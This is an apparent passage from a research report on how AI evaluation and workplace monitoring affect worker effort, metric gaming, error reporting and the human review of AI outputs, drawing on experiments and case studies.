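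Students monitored by the AI also felt less autonomous. Statistically, this feeling could explain their criticism but not their shorter lists. They may have held back ideas in protest or, as Schlund and Zitek suggest, they may have felt uneasy or had trouble concentrating. The experiments counted ideas but did not rate them, and students did not lose pay for listing only a few.

In a further study, 814 people imagined selling by telephone, and their reactions depended on why the employer analysed their calls. When the purpose was to evaluate them, they expected less autonomy under an algorithm than under a person and were slightly more inclined to quit (5.20 against 4.92 out of 7, p = 0.072). When the purpose was only to help them improve, neither difference was significant, and people were less inclined to quit under either supervisor than when they were evaluated. People may therefore object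 less to an algorithm's feedback than to the consequences an employer attaches to it, although imagining a job is a weak test of how people behave in one.

In a larger experiment using real work, *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) asked 1,491 volunteers to write fundraising messages for a food bank. They told the volunteers that either an AI or a group of people would evaluate the messages, and paid some volunteers according to their scores. Among those paid by score, volunteers with an AI evaluator spent about 23 seconds less on the task, which took around five minutes (p = 0.07 to 0.09). Among the rest, the gap was 7 seconds and could easily be due to chance.

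The effect was clearer among volunteers who gave fighting food shortages a lower priority, a group the researchers had decided in advance to examine. These volunteers spent 36 seconds less on the AI-judged message without performance pay and 40 seconds less with it, a fall of 12% to 14%. The researchers detected no fall among more committed volunteers. Like the findings on hand washing in hospitals, this does not fit the simplest version of crowding out.

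The quality of the messages changed less clearly than the time spent on them. Without performance pay, the less committed volunteers wrote messages that human raters scored about 3.5 points lower out of 100 when the judge was an AI rather than a person. With performance pay, there was no clear difference. An employer that measured only time would overestimate the harm to the finished work.

### Where an AI judge did little or no harm

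Job applicants who had to choose whether to continue with an application reacted less to being judged by an AI. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) invited 2,535 real applicants for technology jobs to record answers to interview questions. They told some applicants that an AI would assess the recording and others that the hiring team would. The completion rate was 3 percentage points lower among those told an AI would assess them. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.170), but the data are also consistent with a fall of about 7 points.

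Only 40% of people invited to a recorded interview completed it, compared with 68% of those invited to a live one. An applicant who dislikes talking to a camera may say she dislikes AI hiring, even if she would have accepted an AI's assessment of a live conversation.

Talking to an AI need not be harmful. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then evaluated all the interviews and decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, reports no significant difference in later job performance among hires with performance records. Because people still judged the applicants, this experiment doesn't contradict those that found less effort under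 an AI judge. It suggests that who judges applicants matters more than who interviews them.

In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) hired 382 players of the video game Minecraft to make an iron pickaxe in three ten-minute rounds. After each round, a manager rated the worker as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, for a bonus of 0, 20 or 50 cents. Depending on the group, the manager was a person, an AI that followed rules about how quickly the worker progressed, an AI that had learned from crowdworkers' ratings of gameplay videos, or a person who saw the rule-based AI's recommendation before deciding.

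| Who rated the worker | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Average bonus per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human manager | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29¢ |
| Human manager advised by AI | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26¢ |
| Rule-based AI | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18¢ |
| AI trained on crowdworkers' ratings | 47% | 52% | 1% | 11¢ |
| Workers themselves, beforehand | 8% | 61% | 31% | 28¢ if paid accordingly |

The rule-based AI paid about 40% less than human managers, yet its workers did not report significantly lower motivation or a weaker sense of fairness. The other AI paid about 60% less, and its workers' motivation and sense of fairness both fell. Dong and colleagues warn that employers could use AI for "silent exploitation", because workers may not protest when a machine underpays them.

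The ratings suggest that many workers accepted a rating they had expected, rather than knowingly accepting a pay cut. Most had rated themselves as intermediate, and the rule-based AI usually gave them the same rating. It saved money mainly by almost never rating anyone as advanced. Workers could not talk to one another and had no way of knowing that a human manager would have paid more.

The difference between the two AI managers is also less clear than it looks. The estimated change in motivation was −0.07 under the rule-based AI (95% interval −0.20 to 0.05) and −0.14 under the harsher one (−0.26 to −0.01). The intervals overlap heavily, and a small loss of motivation under the rule-based AI remains possible. Workers reported their own motivation, which might not match how hard they worked.

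### Which explanations the designs support

The best-tested explanation for how people present themselves is what they believe an AI values. Goergen and colleagues asked some participants to write why an algorithm might also be able to judge emotion and intuition. These participants then emphasised their analytical side even less than people with a human assessor did. The researchers assigned this exercise at random, so the study shows that changing the belief changes the behaviour.

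Beliefs about the AI's criteria do not seem to explain how hard people work, however. Abel and colleagues told one group of volunteers that the AI would favour sympathetic, moving and relatable messages. The share who expected emotional language to help rose by roughly 20 percentage points, but the group did not work any longer than others with an AI judge. These beliefs may therefore influence what people put into their work without affecting their effort.

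Doubt about whether the AI can recognise good work is a more promising explanation. In the deterrence model, workers have less reason to take care when the monitor is bad at telling good work from bad, whether they face a penalty or a bonus. Volunteers rated the AI's ability to identify effective messages about 1.1 points out of 10 lower than a person's. Adjusting for this rating reduced the 41-second gap among less committed volunteers without performance pay by about a quarter. But effort fell by similar amounts with and without performance pay, so the chance of a bonus cannot be the whole reason. Volunteers without performance pay may still have wanted the charity to choose the best messages.

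The evidence that perceived unfairness affects effort is weaker. Volunteers considered the AI less fair, but perceived fairness no longer predicted effort once the researchers accounted for doubts about the AI's ability. In the Minecraft study, by contrast, workers who felt fairly treated in one round reported more motivation in the next. Workers under a human manager felt treated much more fairly when the manager rated them at least as highly as they rated themselves. This difference was less than half as large under the rule-based AI.

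Some human managers rated workers with advice from the AI, which helps to separate the effect of the rating from the effect of who delivers it. A disappointing rating affected workers' sense of fairness less under the rule-based AI, but there was no clear sign of this weaker response under the advised managers. This suggests that people take a disappointing rating more personally when it comes from a person, although the advised managers also gave more generous ratings than the AI did.

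Getting less social reward from an AI judge could plausibly affect people's work, but this is largely untested. In the captioning experiment, people judged by a human said a high score made them happier, apart from the money, than people judged by ChatGPT did (4.41 against 4.09 out of 5). This result doesn't show that the difference in feeling changed anyone's captions. A better test would vary how much appreciation a human judge could express while keeping the grades and bonuses the same.

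Weaker shame could explain the pasting. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers to categorise images with AI recommendations, and told them that a human evaluator would help decide who got more work. When the evaluator could see only their accuracy, freelancers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases. When the evaluator could also see how often they switched, the share fell to 26.2%, and accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Freelancers seemed to worry that relying on AI would make them look unsure of their own judgement.

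If people are embarrassed to use AI in front of a person, they may use it more freely when only a machine is judging. But Almog did not test an AI evaluator, and the people writing captions for ChatGPT to judge may have thought it would like text from a chatbot. Telling some of them that their judge could not detect pasted text would help separate these explanations. The freelancers' results show that less shame can improve work when the AI's advice is good. However, an employer that sets targets for AI use gives workers a reason to use it just to meet the target.

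### How far the results apply to newer AI

The AI judges in these experiments were weaker than today's. Almog and colleagues used GPT-4o in November 2024, and Abel and colleagues used GPT-4 for a study they ran in mid-2025. Schlund and Zitek collected their data before the public release of ChatGPT. Their AI supervisor was only a label, so they measured how students responded to the idea of an AI, not to actual judgement by one.

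Better models might reduce the effect if people come to trust their judgement. The findings on self-presentation seem the most likely to change, because a short writing exercise reversed them. The reduction in effort may last longer. In the fundraising experiment, people who used AI at least several times a week had a higher opinion of the AI evaluator's ability, but showed no sign of working harder for it than other volunteers. Frequent users may differ from other people in many ways, so this comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that employers shouldn't count on effort recovering just because workers get used to AI.

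## Gaming the measure and hiding mistakes

Workers who face a penalty can protect themselves by doing better work, but they can also game the score or hide their mistakes. Suppose a support agent has to resolve 40 cases a day, and software counts the cases and checks her written records. She can fake activity by opening and closing empty cases. She can shift her effort to what the software counts by taking quick cases and leaving the long ones to colleagues. She can take risks that the software does not detect, such as not verifying a caller's identity to save a minute. She can conceal an error by reversing a wrong refund instead of reporting it.

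Although all four responses make the employer's records look better than the work, they need different remedies. Better software may expose the empty cases, but it will not get the agent to report her wrong refund if the employer penalizes her for doing so.

### Faking activity

Greater Manchester Police, in England, has published unusually detailed records of employees who faked activity. In October 2025, it announced misconduct investigations into 26 officers, staff and contractors over "key jamming", the repeated pressing of one key, possibly by an object left on the keyboard. Its anti-corruption unit had spent months looking for abnormal keystrokes on work devices. The force withdrew permission to work from home during the investigation and said the line managers of those involved would also face closer scrutiny.

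Two of Greater Manchester Police's quarterly lists of misconduct outcomes, *GMP Misconduct Outcome’s Oct* and *GMP Misconduct Outcome’s April* (2026), include 14 cases of key jamming. The force dismissed four of the people involved, gave one a final written warning, and recorded that it would have dismissed the other nine if they had not already left. According to About Manchester's *Four GMP workers sacked over working from home scam* (2025), the first four had each pretended to work for "thousands of minutes", which is more than 33 hours.

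Wells Fargo, a US bank, fired more than a dozen employees of its wealth- and investment-management unit in May 2024 for "simulation of keyboard activity creating impression of active work", according to regulatory filings quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fires Over a Dozen for ‘Simulation of Keyboard Activity’* (2024).

Neither case shows how common faking is, or that monitoring made anyone idle. Some of these people might have neglected their work just as much without monitoring, and faked activity only because their computers recorded when they were active. The police force did not explain whether it scored staff on keyboard activity or whether the staff just wanted to appear online. The length of the deception is more informative, because a supervisor who doesn't notice that 33 hours of someone's work are missing probably has little idea how much work to expect, and she cannot learn that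 from a count of keystrokes.

Employers can use more software to detect faked activity, but fakers are rare enough that false flags become a problem. Suppose 20 people in a workforce of 10,000 jam their keys, and a detector catches all of them while wrongly flagging 0.2% of everyone else. It flags about 40 people, and about half of them are innocent and might just have a faulty keyboard. An employer can find this out if it investigates each flag instead of dismissing people automatically.

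### A target for using AI

Gaming is easier to study when software saves the content of people's work as well as the amount. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) analysed such records from a large Chinese medical-device company that required its staff to use AI.

The company opened an internal AI assistant to about 5,000 non-production employees in March 2025. The assistant drew on technical documents, customer records and regulations. With it, a salesperson could prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60. Only 14.8% of employees tried it in the first month. The company then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. Employees got a formal warning the first time they missed the target and faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, if they kept missing it.

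The target did get people to try the assistant, and by the end of June 59.1% had used it at least once. However, many seem to have been working towards the target. Among employees who used the assistant in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and only 5% submitted more than 220. People who used it whenever it helped them would have had no reason to stop at 200. Many also left their queries until late in the month. Each working day in the first half accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, and each of the final working days for 7% to 8%.

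Gong and colleagues also had the text of every query. They classed a query as low quality if it was personal, off-task, or an exact repeat of one the same employee had sent earlier that month. An AI classifier used the query's text and the employee's job to decide whether it was off-task. On 1,000 random queries, the classifier agreed closely with the majority verdict of three human readers (a Cohen's kappa of 0.815, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Of the queries made under the 200-query target, 31% were classed as low quality.

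That share is only a rough measure of gaming. An employee could pad her count with slightly reworded questions about her job, which would pass as good use. Another might ask a personal question because he wanted the answer rather than to pad his count. The exact repeats look more deliberate, since employees sent most of them near the monthly deadline.

In July, after employees complained that 200 queries took too long, headquarters lowered the target to 100. Some branches treated the memo announcing the change as a new rule, and others as a guideline that needed confirmation. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched at once, eight switched later and 15 were still enforcing the old target in December.

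| | Target of 200 | Target of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-quality share of queries | 31% | 18% |
| Active users exactly on the target | 12% | 11% |
| Active users more than 10% above the target | 5% | 25% |

The end-of-month surge also shrank. Other things may have changed between the two periods, so Gong and colleagues estimated the effect of the lower target by comparing branches that had switched with branches that had not, in the same months. Switching reduced use by about 29 queries per employee a month, or 30%, and low-quality queries accounted for 26 of the 29. Work-related queries fell by 2.7, which could easily be chance. But the margin of error also includes a drop of about 12 useful queries a month, so the lower target may have reduced useful queries too.

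Monthly sales rose by 7% after the switch among more than 500 salespeople, the only employees whose individual output the researchers could observe. The time saved on queries can hardly explain the whole increase. In a month of 160 working hours, 7% is about 11 hours, so each of the 29 avoided queries would have had to take 23 minutes. The rush of queries at the end of the month may have reduced sales by more than the lost time alone would, if it came when salespeople were trying to close deals. Gong and colleagues raise that possibility but could not separate it from others. The salespeople worked in only eight branches, although leaving out any one of them barely changed the estimate.

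The company's target might have worked better if it had penalised low-quality queries instead of counting all queries. The company could have used a classifier like the researchers' to find them, but it might not have stayed accurate for long. Employees presumably didn't expect anyone to judge the content of their queries, so they had no reason to disguise the padding. If the company had fined them for padding, they could have submitted plausible questions about their work and ignored the answers.

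Some workarounds make a record more accurate, as when a worker gets the system to credit work it missed, and employers should not confuse these with gaming. Amazon warehouse workers call their ways of dealing with the software that tracks their labour "tricks". In *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) interviewed 16 of these workers and found that someone had to resolve discrepancies between the labour the system tracked and the labour people had put in.

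Cheon and Erickson compare the tricks to the games the sociologist Michael Burawoy saw in a factory, where workers sped up their machines to beat their quotas. The games relieved the workers' boredom and increased the employer's output.

### Truck drivers and electronic logs

Padding a query count mostly wastes time. Workers can do more harm when monitoring covers one danger but not another, as US truck drivers' response to electronic logs suggests. Federal rules limit truck drivers' working hours to keep them from driving while exhausted. Drivers used to record their hours in paper logbooks, which were easier to falsify than electronic records. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015) required most drivers to switch to electronic devices, which need no AI, by 18 December 2017. The government expected the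 devices to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, compared small carriers, which mostly waited for the deadline, with eight large carriers that had installed the devices years earlier. Bad weather or heavier traffic should have affected both groups, whereas the mandate changed little for the large carriers. The data covered four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices* summarises the results:

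| Outcome after the mandate | Change | Does the mandated log measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hours violations, single-truck carriers | Down 43% | Yes |
| Unsafe-driving violations, single-truck carriers | Up 26% | No |
| Crashes, small carriers | No fall, possibly a rise | No |

Unsafe driving here includes speeding, frequent lane changes and following too closely. Scott and colleagues call the pattern "offense displacement", a criminology term for responding to enforcement of one rule by breaking another. A carrier that looked only at its logs would have recorded a large improvement in safety.

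Drivers who earn more for covering more miles have a reason to behave this way. Suppose a driver has to cover 660 miles in a day, with a limit of 11 hours. At an average of 55 miles per hour the trip takes 12 hours, but with a paper logbook she could write down 11. Once a device records the true time, she has to average 60 to stay within the limit. If she also spends an hour waiting at a warehouse and that hour counts, she has to average 66. Under the multitask argument, effort should move towards the measured part of a job. Here, the unmeasured part gets worse because the driver is trying to meet the measured limit without losing income.

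The evidence on crashes is less certain than the evidence on hours. Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine, reported a 9% rise in crashes among carriers with two to 20 trucks. In the published article, Scott and colleagues conclude more cautiously that crashes at small firms did not fall relative to large firms and may have increased. Elking (2022) found that the mandate did not reduce road deaths. Together, these results are good evidence that the mandate did not produce the large safety gain the government expected, and weaker evidence that it made roads more dangerous.

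An industry critic disputed the finding on speeding but accepted the one on crashes. CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* reports the critic's view that speeding violations had fallen since the mandate. The two sides may disagree partly because they measured different things. Scott and colleagues compared small carriers with large ones, and speeding is only one kind of unsafe driving.

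The critic's explanation for the fall is useful even if the overall trend is in dispute. Carriers often bought the logging device as part of a larger system that also sent a truck's speed to the office, and drivers slow down when the office can see their speed. Measuring the second danger, in this case speeding, may therefore reduce displacement, but it cannot rule it out. A driver who can neither work longer nor speed can still save time by following too closely or skipping a brake check, and drivers can adapt even to cameras that monitor their attention.

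### Rule-breaking by monitored employees

Truck drivers had a financial reason to speed, but Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2023) argue in *Stripped of agency* that monitoring can also lead people to break rules for a psychological reason. People who feel controlled may feel less responsible for what they do, and then find it easier to act against their own moral standards. Thiel gave the same explanation for the link between monitoring and misconduct in an interview with Brink News.

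*Monitoring your employees at work may actually make them slack off* (Mellor, 2022) reports that researchers first surveyed more than 100 employees and found that those under monitoring were more likely to slack off, work slowly and steal. Like the surveys behind the average link between monitoring and counterproductive behaviour, this one cannot show whether the monitoring or the behaviour came first.

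An experiment with another 200 employees avoids that problem. Thiel and colleagues gave them a series of tasks, told half that they would be monitored electronically, and later gave everyone a chance to cheat. The monitored half were more likely to cheat. Monitoring affected agency less among people who felt fairly treated.

This seems to contradict the result from the call centre, where some employees filed fewer false reports when audits became more frequent. Both results may be right. The call centre checked for one particular lie, so employees could estimate their chance of getting caught. A general announcement of monitoring may weaken people's sense of responsibility without convincing them that they will be caught. If so, an employer who wants to prevent false expense claims would do better to audit the claims than to record everybody's screen. But people in a short experiment had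 no job to lose, and the threat of dismissal might have outweighed the weaker sense of responsibility.

*Surveilling Employees Erodes Trust* (Thiel, McClean and colleagues, 2024) reports two further studies in which performance fell and misconduct rose when supervisors used monitoring to control their staff. Workers' attitudes were likewise worse when employers monitored for appraisal or to prevent losses.

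### A factory line behind a curtain

People also hide good work from observers. Ethan Bernstein, a management researcher at Harvard, studied a huge mobile-phone factory in southern China for *The Transparency Paradox* (2012). Its floor was open so that managers could see every line. Researchers who took jobs on the lines found that workers had invented faster ways to do their tasks but returned to the official method whenever a manager came near. Explaining an improvement took time and might bring a reprimand, so workers found it easier to hide what they had changed.

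Bernstein then had curtains put up around a few randomly chosen lines and compared them with the others for several months. The lines behind curtains produced 10% to 15% more defect-free phones per hour. Workers there could try new methods, swap tasks when one station fell behind, and show one another what they had learned without performing for a visitor.

Only a few lines had curtains, and their workers may have responded partly to the special treatment. Still, output stayed higher for months, longer than one would expect from novelty alone. Workers are also unlikely to have gamed the measure, because it counted working phones, which is close to what the factory wanted from them.

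The curtain hid how people worked, but teammates could still see each other and the factory still counted phones and defects. The experiment therefore supports measuring a group's results while leaving it some privacy over its methods, but does not show that people work better when nobody measures anything.

AI monitoring could remove that privacy, because software can compare every movement on video with the official method. A worker who found a better method would then be wrongly flagged for each phone she assembled. The risk is smaller where everyone already knows the best method. Hospitals could benefit from monitoring hand washing, for example, because a caregiver is unlikely to discover an improvement by skipping it.

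### How penalties corrupt error data

Employers need to know about mistakes to correct their causes, but a penalty gives workers a reason not to report mistakes. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), the organisational psychologist Amy Edmondson compared staff surveys from eight hospital units with the drug errors that investigators found over six months from staff reports and patients' charts. The better-led units had more recorded errors, although she had expected units with better leadership and teamwork to make fewer errors.

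Edmondson suspected that staff in those units were more willing to discuss mistakes. A research assistant who knew neither the error counts nor the survey results observed the units, interviewed staff and ranked the units by how openly people talked about errors. The ranking closely matched the number of recorded errors. Nurses in some units expected their manager to blame them and kept quiet, while nurses in others thought a drug error was too serious to hide.

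With only eight units, Edmondson could not prove that the better-led ones made fewer errors. Their patients might also have needed more drugs, which would create more chances to make a mistake. The study does show that a count of recorded errors depends on both how often people err and how often anyone finds out. An employer that ranked these units by recorded errors could have punished the best managers.

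A penalty can therefore reduce the number of recorded errors while the actual number rises. Suppose an office makes 100 errors a month, 60 from carelessness and 40 from confusing forms. A supervisor finds 20% of all errors, and staff report 60% of the rest. Managers use the reports to fix the worst forms, but new products keep adding confusing ones. The office then penalizes every recorded error, and staff report only 10% of the errors the supervisor misses.

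| Errors per month | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| From carelessness | 60 | 50 |
| From confusing forms | 40 | 70 |
| **True total** | **100** | **120** |
| Found by the supervisor | 20 | 24 |
| Reported by staff | 48 | 10 |
| **Recorded total** | **68** | **34** |

The penalty makes staff more careful, as the deterrence model predicts. But managers no longer hear about the forms, so the forms cause more errors than the extra care prevents. The recorded number of errors halves while the actual number rises by a fifth. A manager who sees only the recorded number would probably keep the penalty, and might increase it.

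Software that checks every item can prevent this mistake if it is good at finding errors. If it caught 90% of them in the same office, the recorded total would rise from 96 to 109, and the manager would notice the problem. This is an advantage of AI monitoring over systems that rely on people to report their own errors. It applies only to errors that the software can recognise, and even then the software may record a wrong entry but not its cause, such as two boxes on the form with nearly identical labels.

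The deterrence model also predicts when people will report their own errors. Let R be the penalty for an error that a worker reports herself, F the penalty for one that the monitor catches, and d the chance that it will catch it. A worker who cared only about penalties would report when

R < d × F

If the monitor catches 90% of errors, cutting the penalty for reported errors by slightly more than 10% is enough to give a worker a selfish reason to report her own. If a supervisor catches 5%, the penalty for a reported error has to be less than a twentieth of the usual one. If the monitor catches nothing, no reduction is enough. The employer then depends on her goodwill, and can at least avoid punishing her when she reports.

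Human overseers of AI systems are often the only people who can report their own mistakes. Suppose an overseer approves an AI system's decision and realises an hour later that it was wrong. If the software that monitors her makes the same mistake as the system she checks, nobody else will find the error. Penalising her for reporting it would discourage her from doing so, and the employer would miss a warning about both systems.

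### Protected reporting in aviation

Aviation has used protected reporting for half a century. In December 1974, an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach chart and a controller's clearance, and everyone on board died. Another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same accident about six weeks earlier. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

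The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aviation, responded with a programme for confidential reports. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. Under this arrangement, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, the agency that studies pilots' mistakes is separate from the one that can punish them. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares what it learns.

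Pilots also benefit directly from reporting. If a pilot sends NASA a report within ten days of a violation and the regulator finds out about it in some other way, the regulator will generally waive a fine or suspension. The violation must have been inadvertent, and accidents and crimes do not qualify. The pilot must also not have had another violation in the previous five years, which limits the protection for people who keep breaking rules. Because reporting lowers her expected penalty, a pilot has a selfish reason to report whenever she thinks somebody may have noticed.

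The number of reports does not measure how often errors occur. Reports about one airport may rise because it has become more dangerous, or only because a safety campaign has encouraged pilots to write in. The reports are useful for their explanations, which a regulator can use to redraw a misleading chart. The number of accidents the system has prevented is also hard to estimate, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades and no country ran a controlled trial.

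Airlines also combine automatic monitoring with protection for pilots. Many analyse recordings of ordinary flights to find events such as unstable landings. In the US programmes, a trusted intermediary, often from the pilots' union, typically holds the key that links a recording to a crew, and can ask the pilots what happened. The regulator generally may not use the data to punish them, except for crimes and deliberate acts. An employer can record almost everything about people's work and still restrict who may identify them and for what purpose.

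### Deciding what to punish

Protecting staff from discipline for every act they report would be hard to defend. A nurse who steals painkillers should not escape discipline by reporting the theft, and staff who follow the rules may lose respect for an employer that tolerates colleagues who don't. Penalties also deter some kinds of deliberate misconduct, as the fall in restaurant theft suggests. The case for protected reporting is strongest for honest mistakes, because penalties do little to prevent them and strongly discourage people from reporting them.

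"Just culture" policies try to draw this line. David Marx, a US engineer and lawyer, set out an influential version for hospitals in 2001, based on the person's conduct instead of the harm that followed:

| Conduct | Example in a hospital | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | A nurse picks the wrong vial from two that look alike | Console the nurse and separate the vials |
| At-risk behaviour | A nurse skips a slow barcode scan, as most colleagues do, without seeing the danger | Coach the nurse and fix the scanner |
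| Reckless behaviour | A nurse knowingly takes a serious and unjustified risk, such as working drunk | Discipline |

Under this policy, a nurse who picks the wrong vial gets the same response whether the patient dies or a colleague notices in time. The mistake is the same either way, and punishing it only when a patient dies would discourage nurses whose mistakes were caught from reporting that the vials are stored dangerously. Many people still find this hard to accept after a death.

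The psychologist James Reason recommended another check, the substitution test, in which a manager asks whether a colleague with similar training could have made the same mistake in the same circumstances. If so, blaming the person is unlikely to prevent the next case. In European aviation law, Regulation 376/2014 similarly protects people whose actions were in keeping with their training and experience, but "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated".

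Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, objects that such categories don't settle the most important question, who gets to apply them. A manager who refused to pay for a faster scanner has an interest in calling the skipped scan reckless. Almost any shortcut also looks more dangerous after an accident than it did at the time. Workers who expect such judgements will stay silent regardless of the written policy. The categories are still better than punishing every error, but staff need to trust whoever applies them and have some way to appeal.

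Monitoring software that penalises people automatically cannot apply the distinction well, because a flag rarely records what the person knew or intended. This matters in the two clearest cases of faked work, where police staff who jammed a key and medical-device employees who repeated a query both produced activity that looked like work. The police staff spent many hours pretending to do their jobs, which is hard to call an honest mistake. The medical-device employees padded their counts to meet a target that many of them found excessive. When the company lowered the target, even people who had used the assistant voluntarily sent fewer low-quality queries. By the substitution test, the target was more to blame than the employees who gamed it.

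## When reviewers of AI output are scored on their agreement

The medical-device employees could meet their target of 200 queries without doing anything useful. An overseer has an even easier target if her employer scores her on how often she agrees with the AI system she checks, because she can reach 100% by approving everything. The target can also prevent her from correcting errors she finds. If the AI is wrong on 100 of 1,000 items and she must agree with it at least 97% of the time, she can override only 30, so at least 70 errors remain however skilled she is.

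Most scoring penalizes a reviewer for decisions that someone later judges to be wrong, which is less crude than scoring her on agreement alone. This can still change how sure she needs to be before she overrides the AI.

### How audits move the override threshold

The model below is an illustration, not an estimate from data. A reviewer looks at an AI system's output, judges the probability q that it is wrong, and approves or overrides it. An expert who always knows the right answer later audits some of her decisions. A wrong override and a missed AI error carry the same penalty. The reviewer knows how often the expert audits each kind of decision, and she cares only about the penalty.

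Like the tennis umpire, she compares the expected penalties for her two possible mistakes. She should override only when

q > override audit rate ÷ (override audit rate + approval audit rate)

If the expert audits overrides and approvals at the same rate, the reviewer overrides whenever she is more than 50% sure that the AI is wrong, which also minimizes her total mistakes. But employers have reasons to audit overrides more often, because they are rare and cause extra work. If the expert audits every override and only 5% of approvals, the threshold rises to 1 ÷ 1.05, or about 95%.

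The table shows how this affects a reviewer with the same sensitivity as the first parts inspector (2). She checks 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and her confidence in her judgments is accurate.

| How sure she must be to override | AI errors caught, of 100 | Correct outputs overridden, of 900 | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46 | 16 | 94% |
| 83% | 18 | 2 | 98% |
| 95% | 6 | 0 | 99% |

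At the 95% threshold, her overrides are almost always right and she rarely disagrees with the AI, so her record looks excellent. She also lets through 94 errors, and the expert finds about five of them. An employer that estimated the AI's error rate from her overrides would get 0.6%, when the true rate is 10%.

### When the scoring AI makes the same mistakes

Auditing every decision solves this problem only if the auditor is right. Suppose a second AI system replaces the expert and scores every decision the reviewer makes. It never marks a correct output as wrong, but it shares a fraction c of the first system's errors, and the reviewer cannot tell which ones.

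If she overrides, she gets a penalty when the first AI was right, and also when it was wrong but the scoring AI has made the same mistake. If she approves, she gets a penalty only when the first AI was wrong and the scoring AI notices. Overriding is the safer choice when

(1 − q) + q × c < q × (1 − c), which means q > 1 ÷ (2(1 − c))

If the systems share no errors, the reviewer gains by overriding the AI only when she is more than 50% sure that it is wrong. This threshold rises to 63% when the systems share a fifth of the errors and to 83% when they share two-fifths (c = 0.4). Once they share half, she never gains by overriding, even when she is certain that the AI is wrong, so she has no reason to examine the output.

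Shared errors do more damage when the scoring AI also checks approvals less often than overrides. If it checks every override but only 5% of approvals, overriding stops being worthwhile once the two systems share about 5% of errors. Systems built on the same underlying model could easily share more than that. The employer would not discover the problem from its own scores, but it might from sentinel tasks, in which it plants a wrong AI output and already knows the right answer.

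Real reviewers care about more than penalties. Suppose a wrong decision troubles the reviewer as much as a penalty does, even if nobody notices it. With every decision checked and half the errors shared, she would override the output only when she was more than 67% sure it was wrong. If the employer tripled the penalty, her threshold would rise to 80%. A larger penalty, which gives a worker more reason to take care in the deterrence model, here gives a conscientious reviewer more reason to approve output she believes is wrong.

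The model leaves out several things that could help the reviewer. She might know from experience where both systems tend to fail, or be able to pass a doubtful case to a colleague. She might also have a right of appeal, which would reduce the expected penalty when the scoring AI flags a correct override.

### Being seen to rely on AI

Some pressures instead make reviewers more willing to override the AI. In Almog's image-sorting experiment, for example, freelancers switched to the AI's answer 14% less often when an evaluator could see them do it, and they became less accurate.

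The AI was right 85% of the time, while the freelancers were right about 55% of the time before they saw its answer. When they disagreed with it, freelancers whose switching was private took its answer in 64% of cases, and those whose switching was visible did so 8 percentage points less often.

Workers in the visible group did not make up for this by choosing more carefully when to reject the AI's answer. Their extra rejections were about as useful as random ones. When Almog randomly cancelled 14% of the switches to the AI's answer in the private group's results, that group's average gain from the AI fell from 23.8 to 20.4 points, almost exactly the visible group's gain (20.3).

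The instructions should have discouraged this behaviour, because they told workers that the evaluator would look for people likely to be accurate on the same AI-assisted task. Some workers also learned that the evaluator already knew about their strong record on the platform, but they relied on the AI no more than the others in the visible group.

Their worry had some basis. Almog later asked 93 rehired workers to score other workers' profiles and paid them more if the person they were matched with did well. The scorers added about 1 point for each percentage point of accuracy and subtracted 0.36 for each percentage point of reliance on AI. In Almog's model, a worker who expected such scoring would keep any answer of her own that she was more than 49% sure of (85 minus 36), even though the AI's answer was right 85% of the time.

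An agreement score would have pushed these freelancers the other way, toward the AI's answers, and in this task that would have made them more accurate. Someone who always took the AI's answer would have been right 85% of the time, compared with 79.1% for the group whose reliance was private. But an employer could get that 85% from the AI without freelancers, so the overseers worth paying are those who do better with the AI than it does alone. Their share fell from 24.7% to 18.5% when reliance was visible.

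A higher override threshold is therefore harmful only if the overrides it prevents are good, and many are not. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of the bail judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of those judges' overrides were no better than random.

### Cover for following a recommendation

Bail decisions also provide evidence of pressure to agree. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied about 131,000 cases in Kentucky, where officials used a 12-question checklist to rate each defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. A court officer could tell the judge the rating over the phone, and the judge set bail within minutes. In June 2011, the state began recommending that judges not require money bail from defendants rated low or moderate. Judges could depart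 from the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

The checklist stayed the same, so the recommendation gave judges no new information about a defendant's risk. Yet the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, relative to high-risk defendants, for whom there was no recommendation. This suggests that judges used algorithms for more than their predictions.

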